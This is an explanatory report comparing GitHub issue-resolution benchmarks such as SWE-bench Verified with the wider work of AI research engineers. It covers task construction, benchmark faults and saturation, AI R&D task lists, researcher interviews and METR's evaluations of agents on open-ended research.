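# Research-engineering skills that GitHub issue-resolution benchmarks do not test

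## What a GitHub issue task tests and what a research engineer does

An issue-resolution benchmark tests how well an AI model can repair existing software. Programmers keep much of the world's open-source code on GitHub, a website where each project has a repository, the folder that holds all its files. Users report faults or request additions there by writing issues. The benchmark gives a model the repository and the text of an issue. The model returns a patch, a set of changes to the code, and a program runs tests on the patched project. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 such tasks from 12 open-source Python projects.

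Research engineering is the work of building, running, debugging and interpreting machine-learning experiments. Some of this work is just like resolving a GitHub issue, but a good deal of it isn't. People nonetheless treat scores on GitHub issue benchmarks as a measure of more than bug fixing. Because people who build AI systems write code for much of the working day, a model that writes good patches can seem most of the way to doing AI research, but whether it is depends on the rest of the job.

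### How a task comes about

Every task began as a pull request, a change that a programmer proposed to a project. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests to build *SWE-bench*, the benchmark from which the Verified set comes. They kept those that the project's maintainers had accepted and merged into the code, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. A test here is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the outcome with the correct one. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

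*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) puts the same construction into symbols. In a simplified version, R is the repository before the fix, H is the human programmer's patch and M is the model's patch. A pull request can become a task only if some test fails on R and passes on R + H. The model gets R and the issue text, but not H or the tests that will grade M. The scoring program then runs two groups of tests on R + M. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch fixed the fault, and the pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both R and R + H, check whether it broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

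Many of the original SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of them, with three developers on each task, and removed any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix, and that the screening removed 68.3%. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was a mistake. The grading test required a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is due to be removed) in an exact wording that the maintainers settled on only later, in a discussion the model is not given.

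Dropping tasks with unclear requests is right for a fair exam, but it makes the score a less complete measure of engineering in general. Users commonly half-describe a problem, and teams commonly work out the answer in conversation. The remaining tasks cover only work where the request is already clear.

### A five-line fix

The surviving tasks are mostly small. Brand and Denain (2025) describe one from sympy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. The issue reported a simple fault that a reader with little knowledge of sympy could understand, and it included a proposed fix. The reviewers judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes. The maintainers' fix changed five lines and differed slightly from the proposal.

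A model can complete such a task in a few steps. It reads the issue, searches the repository for the faulty function, triggers the error, edits a few lines, perhaps runs the project's existing tests, and submits the patch. The grading test can closely match the issue. In another sympy task, which OpenAI published with its test, the user reports that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashes because the function reads a variable before it has a value. The grading test calls `kernS` on the same string and requires the expression 2x/(x−1), so anyone who had read the issue could more or less write the test.

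In an earlier analysis, Aleithan and colleagues called the proposed fixes a "solution leak" that makes the benchmark unrealistic. Brand and Denain disagree because good bug reports in open-source projects often contain a suggested fix. They seem right that this is realistic for software maintenance. But a suggested fix also leaves the model less to diagnose, which matters when using the score to judge ability at other kinds of work.

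Their figures for all 500 tasks support the same conclusion. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9%, and refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does, 4%. Reviewers expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. They estimated more than four hours for only three tasks. The human patches changed 5 lines on average in the quickest group, 14 in the next, and 50 in the group estimated at one to four hours. The web framework Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, and five of the 12 projects supply more than 80%.

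The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix six of the issues. Four were labeled as taking under 15 minutes, but they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain note that six issues are too few to correct the estimates, though even the slowest of those four took less than a morning.

### Where the scores stand

A language model only produces text, so to have it fix a bug, developers turn it into an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line. The model issues a command, receives the output, and decides on the next command. The software and prompts that make this possible are called the scaffold, or harness. The maintainers of SWE-bench compare models in a scaffold that offers only a command line. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to the score. Brand and Denain cite results for OpenAI's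 GPT-4o of 23% in one scaffold and 33.2% in another, so a score always reflects both the model and the scaffold.

That 33.2% was the best GPT-4o result when OpenAI released the Verified set in August 2024. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%. On September 1, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from the benchmarking company Vals AI, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%. Of the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, Opus 5 resolved 90% and DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved all. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated.

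OpenAI had already given up on SWE-bench Verified, for two reasons it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first was that many tasks were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found that 59.4% had faults in the tests or the description serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. The second reason was contamination, since the tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks.

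Later scores look surprisingly high given the audit, which identified about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the set. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 that experienced engineers considered close to unsolvable. Better guesses about a project's habits might explain some of these passes, but memorization probably explains more. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

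OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

The scores still have value. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. Contamination weakens that inference somewhat, but there is now little reason to doubt that the best models can do this kind of repair. The last few points on the benchmark provide almost no information, and what a near-perfect score implies for AI research depends on how closely a research engineer's job resembles the tasks.

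### The training run

Much of a research engineer's work centers on training runs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run fits those numbers to data. The program feeds the network a batch of data and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. It then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter a little that way, and repeats the process with the next batch, often many thousands of times.

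A language model's loss on one word is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 1.39 if p was 0.25 and about 0.69 if p was 0.5. During training, the average loss over a large amount of text falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and engineers spend a lot of time looking at plots of this curve.

The optimizer is the rule for how far to move each parameter. The simplest one subtracts a fixed fraction of the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The update is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a step size that the engineer picks. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that a parameter with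 large gradients does not take outsized steps. An engineer might switch optimizers because two of them can reach different losses from the same data and the same amount of computation.

Chance also affects the result, because the parameters start at random values and the data usually arrives in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and changing only the seed slightly changes the final loss. An engineer also needs a baseline, which is the existing method or result that a new one is compared against. For a team that already trains models, the baseline is normally its current recipe.

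*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition trained its model of that name. Pan and colleagues credit the gains to better infrastructure, more stable training, better data and new techniques for long tasks. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They write that long runs are prone to entropy collapse, in which the model's behavior loses variety and it stops exploring, and to instability from numerical drift. A run with either problem can continue without any error message, so an engineer has to notice the problem before anyone can write an issue about it.

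### The optimizer question

Suppose the head of a team that trains language models sends an engineer one line: "Should we replace the optimizer in our next training run?" The team uses Adam, and someone has read that a newer optimizer reaches a lower loss with the same amount of computation. The engineer needs to give the team a recommendation, the evidence for it, and perhaps some code.

This request differs from the sympy fix in at least six ways that seem to matter. The list and its order are this report's own, not taken from a published source, and someone else might well divide the job differently.

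One difference is how success is defined. For the sympy fix, a test checks whether `kernS` returns the right expression. The test may be a bad one, as OpenAI's reviewers found, but it still determines the score. For an optimizer, the engineer has to settle with the team what would count as a reason to switch, because "better" could mean several things. It might mean a lower loss after the same number of steps or after the same number of hours, which can give opposite answers if the new optimizer is slower per step. The new optimizer might also lower the loss but use more memory, or do well in most runs but occasionally ruin one.

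The bug fix also comes with its problem already chosen. A user reported the fault, and the maintainers considered it worth fixing. The team lead has chosen a question too, but nobody has established that it is the right one. The model may be limited by its data, in which case a week spent on the optimizer would be wasted. The engineer also has to choose which alternatives to try and how large a model to test them on, whereas the issue text for the sympy fix settles nearly all such choices.

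The `kernS` report has an error message and a single line of code that reproduces the crash in seconds. In the optimizer case, nothing is broken at first. If the new optimizer gives a worse loss, the same curve could mean that the optimizer really is worse, that the engineer picked a poor learning rate, or that the new code has a silent bug, which makes results wrong without a crash or an error message.

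The biggest difference may be how much time and money it takes to test a change. Epoch AI ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in about an hour on one machine with 32 processor cores. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.10. An agent fixing a bug can therefore run the project's tests after every edit and lose only a few seconds on a wrong guess. Testing an optimizer, however, requires training a model. Even a scaled-down trial can occupy expensive chips for hours, and the full-scale run may be too expensive to do twice. The engineer therefore has to rely on smaller runs and hope that the results hold at full scale.

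A bug-fix patch usually gives the same result each time it is tested. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute's notes on its current method, leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, for instance because a test needs network access. An engineer can fix such defects in the setup, but variation between seeds is part of training itself. If the new optimizer beats Adam by 0.01 and a change of seed alone moves the loss by 0.01, one run of each is weak evidence that the new optimizer is better. Repeating runs helps but takes more compute. Comparing two optimizers at five learning rates with three seeds already takes 30 runs, all at a single model size.

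Finally, the bug fix takes one sitting. Opus 5 took less than ten minutes per task on average in Vals AI's runs, and an agent that works for ten minutes can keep everything it has done in context. The optimizer question might begin with a few small runs in an afternoon, continue with larger ones overnight, and change direction the next morning after an unexpected result. By the second week, the engineer needs to remember why the third learning rate was dropped, whether the early runs used the old data, and what the team lead originally wanted to know.

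Research engineers also fix many ordinary bugs, and the benchmark is a reasonable guide to how well an agent can do that work. Suppose the team adopts a new optimizer and the program that saves the model's state starts to crash because the file format has no place for the optimizer's extra running averages. The error message includes the line that failed, a tiny model reproduces the crash in seconds, and everyone agrees on what a working save looks like. This task is much like a GitHub issue, and the engineer would be right to give it to an agent.

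## What tasks AI research consists of

The engineer with the optimizer question can hand an occasional crash to an agent, but it is hard to say how much of the job that covers without a list of its tasks. Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks and ask which ones a machine can do. Their standard source for task lists is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Its closest entry to an AI researcher at a leading company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed there is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which fits the five-line sympy fix and the two-week optimizer study equally well.

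### Epoch AI's list

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a first attempt at a more detailed list of tasks for AI research and development alone. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho collected more than sixty tasks from earlier studies and brainstorming, then sorted them into six categories that roughly follow a project from start to finish: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI published the list in June 2026 in a newsletter for informal pieces, and the views are the three researchers' own.

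They worry that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that models can complete. They point out that coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and with no clear criterion for success, is different from training a small, old language model a little further. With a list of research tasks, a forecaster can at least see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

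The "run" category, for example, has three parts. The first is monitoring training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting runs back on course. The second is keeping large clusters of machines working, busy and quick to recover from faults. The third is keeping the models that customers use stable and fast. Denain and colleagues divided each part into individual tasks, and split a task further whenever its pieces would plausibly become automatable at very different times. They also went into more detail on tasks that take research judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

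Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far the three researchers think current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is an occasional convenience, for looking something up or polishing a write-up. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, and the person still makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. An agent that repairs the crash in the optimizer project's saving program would probably get a 4 if the engineer has to check the patch, and a 5 if nobody has to.

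The table below compares the optimizer question with an ordinary GitHub issue across the six categories. Epoch AI did not make this comparison, and some of the entries are debatable.

| Category | In the optimizer question | In an issue-resolution task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Ask whether the optimizer or something else, such as the data, is holding the model back | Absent: a user and the maintainers have already chosen the fault |
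| Design | Choose which optimizers, model sizes, learning rates and seeds to compare | Mostly absent: the agent chooses how to repair the code, often with a suggested fix to hand |
| Build | Write the new optimizer and the scripts that launch the runs | Present, as small changes to existing code |
| Run | Launch the training runs, watch them and rescue those that go wrong | In miniature: the agent runs short tests |
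| Analyze | Decide whether a difference of 0.01 in the loss is real | In part: the agent has to find the cause of a fault, but tests settle whether the repair works |
| Communicate | Give the team a recommendation and the evidence for it | Absent: only the patch counts |

GitHub issue-resolution benchmarks seriously test only one of the six categories, "build". Researchers do not divide their time evenly among the categories, so "build" could take up more than a sixth of it.

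### Where researchers' time goes

Most of what outsiders know about how AI research divides into tasks comes from a handful of interviews. For *Automation of AI R&D* (Epoch AI, August 2024), Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four of them had worked on large language models at leading companies or on the main open-source models, and two of the eight were graduate students.

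The participants described research as a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, analyzes the result and starts again, while also reading other people's work and talking to colleagues. One loop can contain another. For example, someone coding a new network design may get a result that makes no sense, and must then guess at a cause and design a smaller experiment to check it before returning to the original question.

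Six of the eight stressed how much the early planning matters, and one explained that a project on an unimportant topic can't really recover from that choice. From their descriptions, though, this planning takes little time, and coding and debugging take far more. One participant thought that debugging, if it includes everything after the code first fails to work, takes about 70% of coding time. Another had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a less compute-intensive form of the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. The more senior people did less engineering themselves, mainly because they managed others who did it.

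Researchers gave these estimates from memory, without timing their work. Owen calls the estimates approximate and suggests recording researchers' screens to get better ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time.

Owen also sorted the tasks by how easily the participants expected AI to take them over. He listed writing the first version of an experiment, debugging, and monitoring training runs as easier. He listed high-level planning and analyzing results as harder, because both require deep reasoning in new situations. It was unclear where detailed planning, making existing code run faster or use less memory, and organizing runs across many machines belonged.

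All eight participants expected automation over the next five years to center on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only modest help. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

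Less than halfway through those five years, the two optimists look closest to being right about coding. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that some of the strongest engineers he has met now leave almost all their coding to AI, and Google's figure that AI generates half of its new code. Neither settles the argument with the pessimists, who were talking about the pace of research, because a team can produce code much faster without learning much more from it.

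Owen asked participants what it would mean if an agent could do two test tasks unaided. The first was to swap sparse attention into an existing model, train it further and report its performance. Five participants thought such an agent would greatly speed up their work. One of them put the skill at 60% of their own time, while another participant put it at "hours or days in a multi-month project". The second task was to fix an error in GPU code. Six participants thought this skill would speed up their work, though some pointed out that the hardest bugs produce wrong results without raising an error. GitHub issues seldom describe such silent bugs.

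### Dividing the work by role

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It divides AI research by job title. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and allocate compute. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, find savings, build simulated environments and assemble datasets.

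The division between engineers and scientists is less clear for analysis. Toner and colleagues map an earlier study's categories onto the two roles and count analyzing results as closer to engineers' work, but they also assign unexpected results to scientists. Both placements make sense, because analyzing results involves two quite different abilities, which a single rating would average. Checking whether a new optimizer beat Adam in a table of 30 runs is routine, while working out why it did better at one model size and worse at another could require the best person on the team.

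They also divide the work into four levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Issue-resolution tasks belong to the bottom level. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two. *TastyBench*, an early project to measure research judgment in language models, also reports many tests of engineering and few of anything else. The lack of benchmarks doesn't mean that AI is bad at the upper levels. Chan and colleagues mention an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

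### One task on several lists

Monitoring training runs appears on all of these lists, but how hard it seems depends a great deal on how the task is described. Owen's participants described repetitive, time-consuming work that one of them called "babysitting", and Owen classed it as easier to automate but cautioned that it may need high reliability. Toner and colleagues describe it as making sure that an experiment does not crash. Chan and colleagues call monitoring large runs particularly tricky because it relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and they found little data on how much AI helps. Epoch AI's version includes recovering runs that have gone wrong.

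A short script can detect a crash, but recognizing the entropy collapse that Pan and colleagues described requires an understanding of training, because the run continues. An agent could deserve a 5 for detecting crashes and a much lower rating for rescuing a run from entropy collapse, so splitting tasks matters a lot here.

Organizing and monitoring runs is also a bigger part of the job for some people than for others. Only two of Owen's eight participants described it as substantial work, and both found it a significant challenge. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it. Monitoring would probably not make the list in a survey of graduate students, but it might rank near the top among people responsible for a company's largest training run.

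### If AI did every task

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing every employee with 30 digital copies that have the same skills and think 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much thinking, while compute for experiments would grow only at its usual rate. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were.

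Most interviewees attributed the gap between 900 and 20 to the time experiments take to run. The interviewers then asked to what extent better work could get around this limit, and the answers give some indication of where human researchers currently waste effort. The first three columns of estimates below cover the experimental part of a project, and the last column covers the whole project.

| Researcher | No experiment ever has a bug | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
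|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Less than fixing all bugs | More than fixing all bugs | About the same as fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster | 5% faster |

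Four of the five researchers ranked smaller experiments highest among the three experimental gains. The skill is finding the smallest run that still gives a trustworthy answer, which is hard because some methods work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may have no effect on a model as small as GPT-2.

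The gains from removing bugs depend on what counts as a bug. Some of the researchers wanted to count cases where someone misunderstands a question, builds the experiment correctly, and learns only from the results that the question was misguided. No test suite would catch that mistake. Ordinary coding errors do less harm in the largest runs than one might expect, because teams usually find them in smaller trials first.

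### How far to trust a task list

The disagreement in Forethought's table is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single rating. Five people with experience at leading companies gave estimates of the value of bug-free experiments ranging from 5% to a factor of five. Epoch AI's ratings come from three people outside those companies, who call the ratings "quite subjective" and suggest internal benchmarks as a better method. Epoch AI also acknowledges in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that the most consequential AI research happens inside companies that outsiders can't see into very well.

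The lists are also connected through Owen's. Chan and colleagues say that theirs roughly follows it, *TastyBench* builds on it, and Denain and colleagues thank Owen for feedback. Agreement among the lists is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and it still depends a good deal on the eight interviews of 2024.

An unweighted list of research tasks counts them all equally. Suppose AI fully automates 50 of 60 tasks, or 83%. If the other ten take up half of researchers' time and people continue to do them at the old speed, the work as a whole can go at most twice as fast. If those ten take 5% of the time, the limit is 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it is one of the patterns that Toner and colleagues consider for the future of AI research. Time is an imperfect weight too, because choosing a research question takes little time, but a bad choice can waste all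 the time spent on the other tasks.

Averaging the ratings would also hide how much work agents can do alone. An average of 4 could mean that every task is rated 4, or that most are rated 5 and a few are rated 1. In the first case, a person still has to supervise and approve each task, and work that agents finish overnight waits until morning for review. In the second, agents could do long stretches of the work alone. The step from 4 to 5 probably matters more for the speed of research than the steps below it.

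The most basic objection, which Denain and colleagues raise themselves, is that AI need not do research the way people do. For instance, an AI system might not need to write a memo of key takeaways if it can pass information to other AI systems another way. One of Forethought's researchers thought it highly unlikely that AI would differ from people only in speed, and expected it to be much better at some things and worse at others.

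In the optimizer question, an engineer who needs a day to code each comparison has to choose carefully which three to make. An agent that can code fifty in an hour would plausibly need less of that judgment, as long as there are enough chips to run all fifty. But most of Forethought's researchers expected chips to be the scarce resource, which would make choosing well more important.

New tasks could also appear. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs a new contribution that AI can't yet make. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may shift toward verifying that AI has designed and run its experiments correctly. This could be harder than it sounds. One of Owen's participants said that writing the code yourself, and seeing every decision it involves, is part of how you debug it later.

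## Working toward a goal with no agreed test of success

The engineer with the optimizer question starts without knowing what a right answer would look like. This can happen for three reasons, and agents handle them very differently.

The team lead may know exactly what they want but describe it badly. "Should we replace the optimizer?" might mean "Find out whether the new optimizer reaches a lower loss than Adam on the same chips in the same time, without using more memory." The engineer can get the missing details by asking or by reading the notes from the team's last training run.

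Even when a request is complete, a program may not be able to score the answer. Suppose a team lead says a new optimizer must produce a better model at full size for the same cost. The goal is clear, but the team will never see how the optimizer it rejects would have done at full size, so colleagues have to judge an argument based on smaller runs.

Sometimes nobody has chosen the goal yet. The lead may just want the next model to be better, and the optimizer was the first idea that came to mind. Asking for more detail won't help, because the lead doesn't have any.

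### Requests that leave out details

SWE-bench Verified has few vague requests because OpenAI's reviewers removed them. One reviewer's objection was enough to remove an issue, so the set probably also lost issues that the other two reviewers could have worked with.

Researchers have since rewritten the Verified issues to make them vague again. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) compares agents on the original issues and vaguer versions of them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also separates the kinds of information that an issue can contain. GPT-5 labels which kinds appear in each of the 500 issues, and each issue then gets three rewrites that leave out different selections of them. The researchers checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand to make sure that the intended information was gone and that the text still resembled a plausible issue. Since the repository and the correct fix don't change, a drop in an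 agent's success on a rewrite roughly measures how much the missing information helped.

*Ambig-SWE* compares these artificial issues with real ones that reviewers had marked as unclear. The real issues contained more code snippets, error messages, links and reproduction steps, as well as more unfinished sentences. An agent can search for an error message even when the rest of the report rambles, so the artificial issues may be harder than most vague real ones, although some real ones give just as little detail.

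*Ambig-SWE* does not test agents on naturally vague issues, because no complete versions of them exist for comparison. Researchers can measure how much missing detail lowers an agent's performance only when somebody has the detail, and perhaps nobody does for the optimizer question.

Even carefully written prompts can leave requirements unstated. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, counts a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and most of the models that pass the task skip it. By that rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark have underspecified prompts, even though its creators wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. In two of those tasks, every attempt that the auditors examined passed the official tests but failed a new test that the reference solution passes. It is hard to call those attempts wrong, because the reference solution contains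 a decision that nobody wrote down and the agents made a different one.

In an ordinary job, an engineer who notices a gap between the goal and the tests can ask about it. Noticing the gap is harder, because the finished work passes every existing test.

### Hill-climbing

Once a request has a fixed measure of success, an agent can improve its result by hill-climbing. It makes a small change, runs the program, keeps the change if the score improved, undoes it if not, and repeats. It doesn't need to know why a change worked, and a bad idea wastes only one run.

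Persistence can therefore make up for a lack of insight. If only one idea in a hundred helps, an agent that tries a single idea will almost certainly fail, while an agent that tries 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works. This calculation assumes that the ideas are independent and that the score is precise enough to show the gain, and neither assumption is safe in machine learning.

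Fixing the measure turns part of the optimizer question into this kind of task. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, on eight Nvidia H100 chips, to a set loss on text held back from training. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the earliest records introduced an optimizer called Muon, which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. So the contest has produced at least one answer that teams like the engineer's would care about.

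One track of the contest allows changes only to the optimizer, the schedules, the initial parameter values and some other settings, and scores entries by the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. The company Prime Intellect let two agents work on it for two weeks using spare chips. According to *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents made about 10,000 runs, and both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps. The better one, running Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930.

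That is a 2% gain in steps, not hours, on a much narrower question than the one the team lead asked. The contest's models also have at most a few hundred million parameters, and a gain at that size may disappear in a model hundreds of times larger.

Agents have improved at this sort of work very quickly. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic article, reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The comparison slightly favors the models, since a person who worked for weeks would presumably get well past 4. The speedrun's contributors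 reached 31 times, though they started from different code and took nearly two years.

Agents' gains from hill-climbing can also level off. In a July 2026 note on the same contest, METR (2026) asked how much one can spend on an agent before a person becomes better value. METR gave several models a recent record to improve on, with constant access to chips, and compared their gains with an estimate that people need about $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The agents stopped being better value after between $0 and $3,000 of spending. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements and then fell behind the human rate, while the apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR reran their final code. The human figure comes mostly from interviews with two contributors, and METR calls it highly uncertain, but a different figure would not change the shape of the agents' curves,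 which rise early and then flatten.

METR explains the flattening with an analogy to apple-picking. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement will find those on a small budget, and running it again won't help it find the others. If this is right, a good score on a small budget is a poor guide to what an agent would achieve with a large one. But the newest of these results are several model generations old, and later models appear to score higher.

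### Results that only an expert can judge

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after getting access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the findings on ability. Where progress is easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security holes or speeding up code, agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or the ability to anticipate an adversary. Research engineering rarely requires stealth, but it depends heavily on strategic judgment.

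METR found the same pattern in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it tested for ten business days before release. Anthropic published METR's findings in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). METR used three tasks.

Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of the contest described above, so it has a clear numerical score. Mythos 5.1 did much better on it than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, two earlier Anthropic models, and METR called the performance particularly impressive.

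In Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. The subject, going by the *Progress Report*, is how to mimic sunlight. The agent has to decide which properties of sunlight matter, which sources to believe and when it has done enough research. It has no score to track as the report improves, so it has to judge its own draft. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level.

It also fell short of experts on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset for testing how well models judge arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) defines a conceptual question as one with no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for settling it, but on which people can still make progress by debating. Most philosophical questions fit this definition. Because there are no accessible answers to score against, experts rated individual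 arguments. People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular objection is weak.

One example is a short argument against the old claim that no set of facts can tell you what you ought to do. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is plausible but wrong, because the premise is only a statement about what somebody believes, and the three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. They gave nearly full marks to a critic who attacked the second premise, since anyone who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true is already endorsing her moral ones. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, scored the strength of the first objection at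 0.9.

According to Epoch AI, the dataset now holds 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't agree perfectly, the practical ceiling is about 85. A program can compute this score only because people have already rated the arguments, which takes 5 to 15 minutes even for a short argument.

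Research engineers face a similar task whenever a colleague objects to their evidence. For a recommendation about optimizers, "you only tested small models" is a serious objection, while "you used an old version of the plotting library" usually isn't. Cooper and colleagues' dataset covers AI safety and decision theory as well as ethics. But nobody has shown that a model's score on it predicts how well the model would weigh evidence about training runs, so it seems reasonable to treat the LMCA result as a hint.

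METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 is especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure and plenty of objective feedback. It tentatively thinks that much AI research offers less feedback than the usual tests do, and that this feedback takes more resources to get. Such work depends more on foresight, prediction and the ability to create one's own feedback loops, and METR judged the model still below expert level in these skills. An Anthropic researcher described the same weakness to METR in an interview. Anthropic had decided, for its own reasons, that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research.

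That interview makes the agreement less impressive, and the test was small. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and used the three tasks as a supplement. "Below expert level" could also mean just below or far below. The contrast between the tasks is still informative because the same model attempted all three, and because the contrast matches what METR had found across four companies in the spring.

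Part of the contrast may come from training. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized the models for tasks similar to the speedrun. A score that guides an agent during a task can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so developers can train on many such tasks. They have no equally easy way to reward a good report on sunlight. If this is the main cause, agents' judgment could improve fairly quickly once someone finds a reliable way to grade it.

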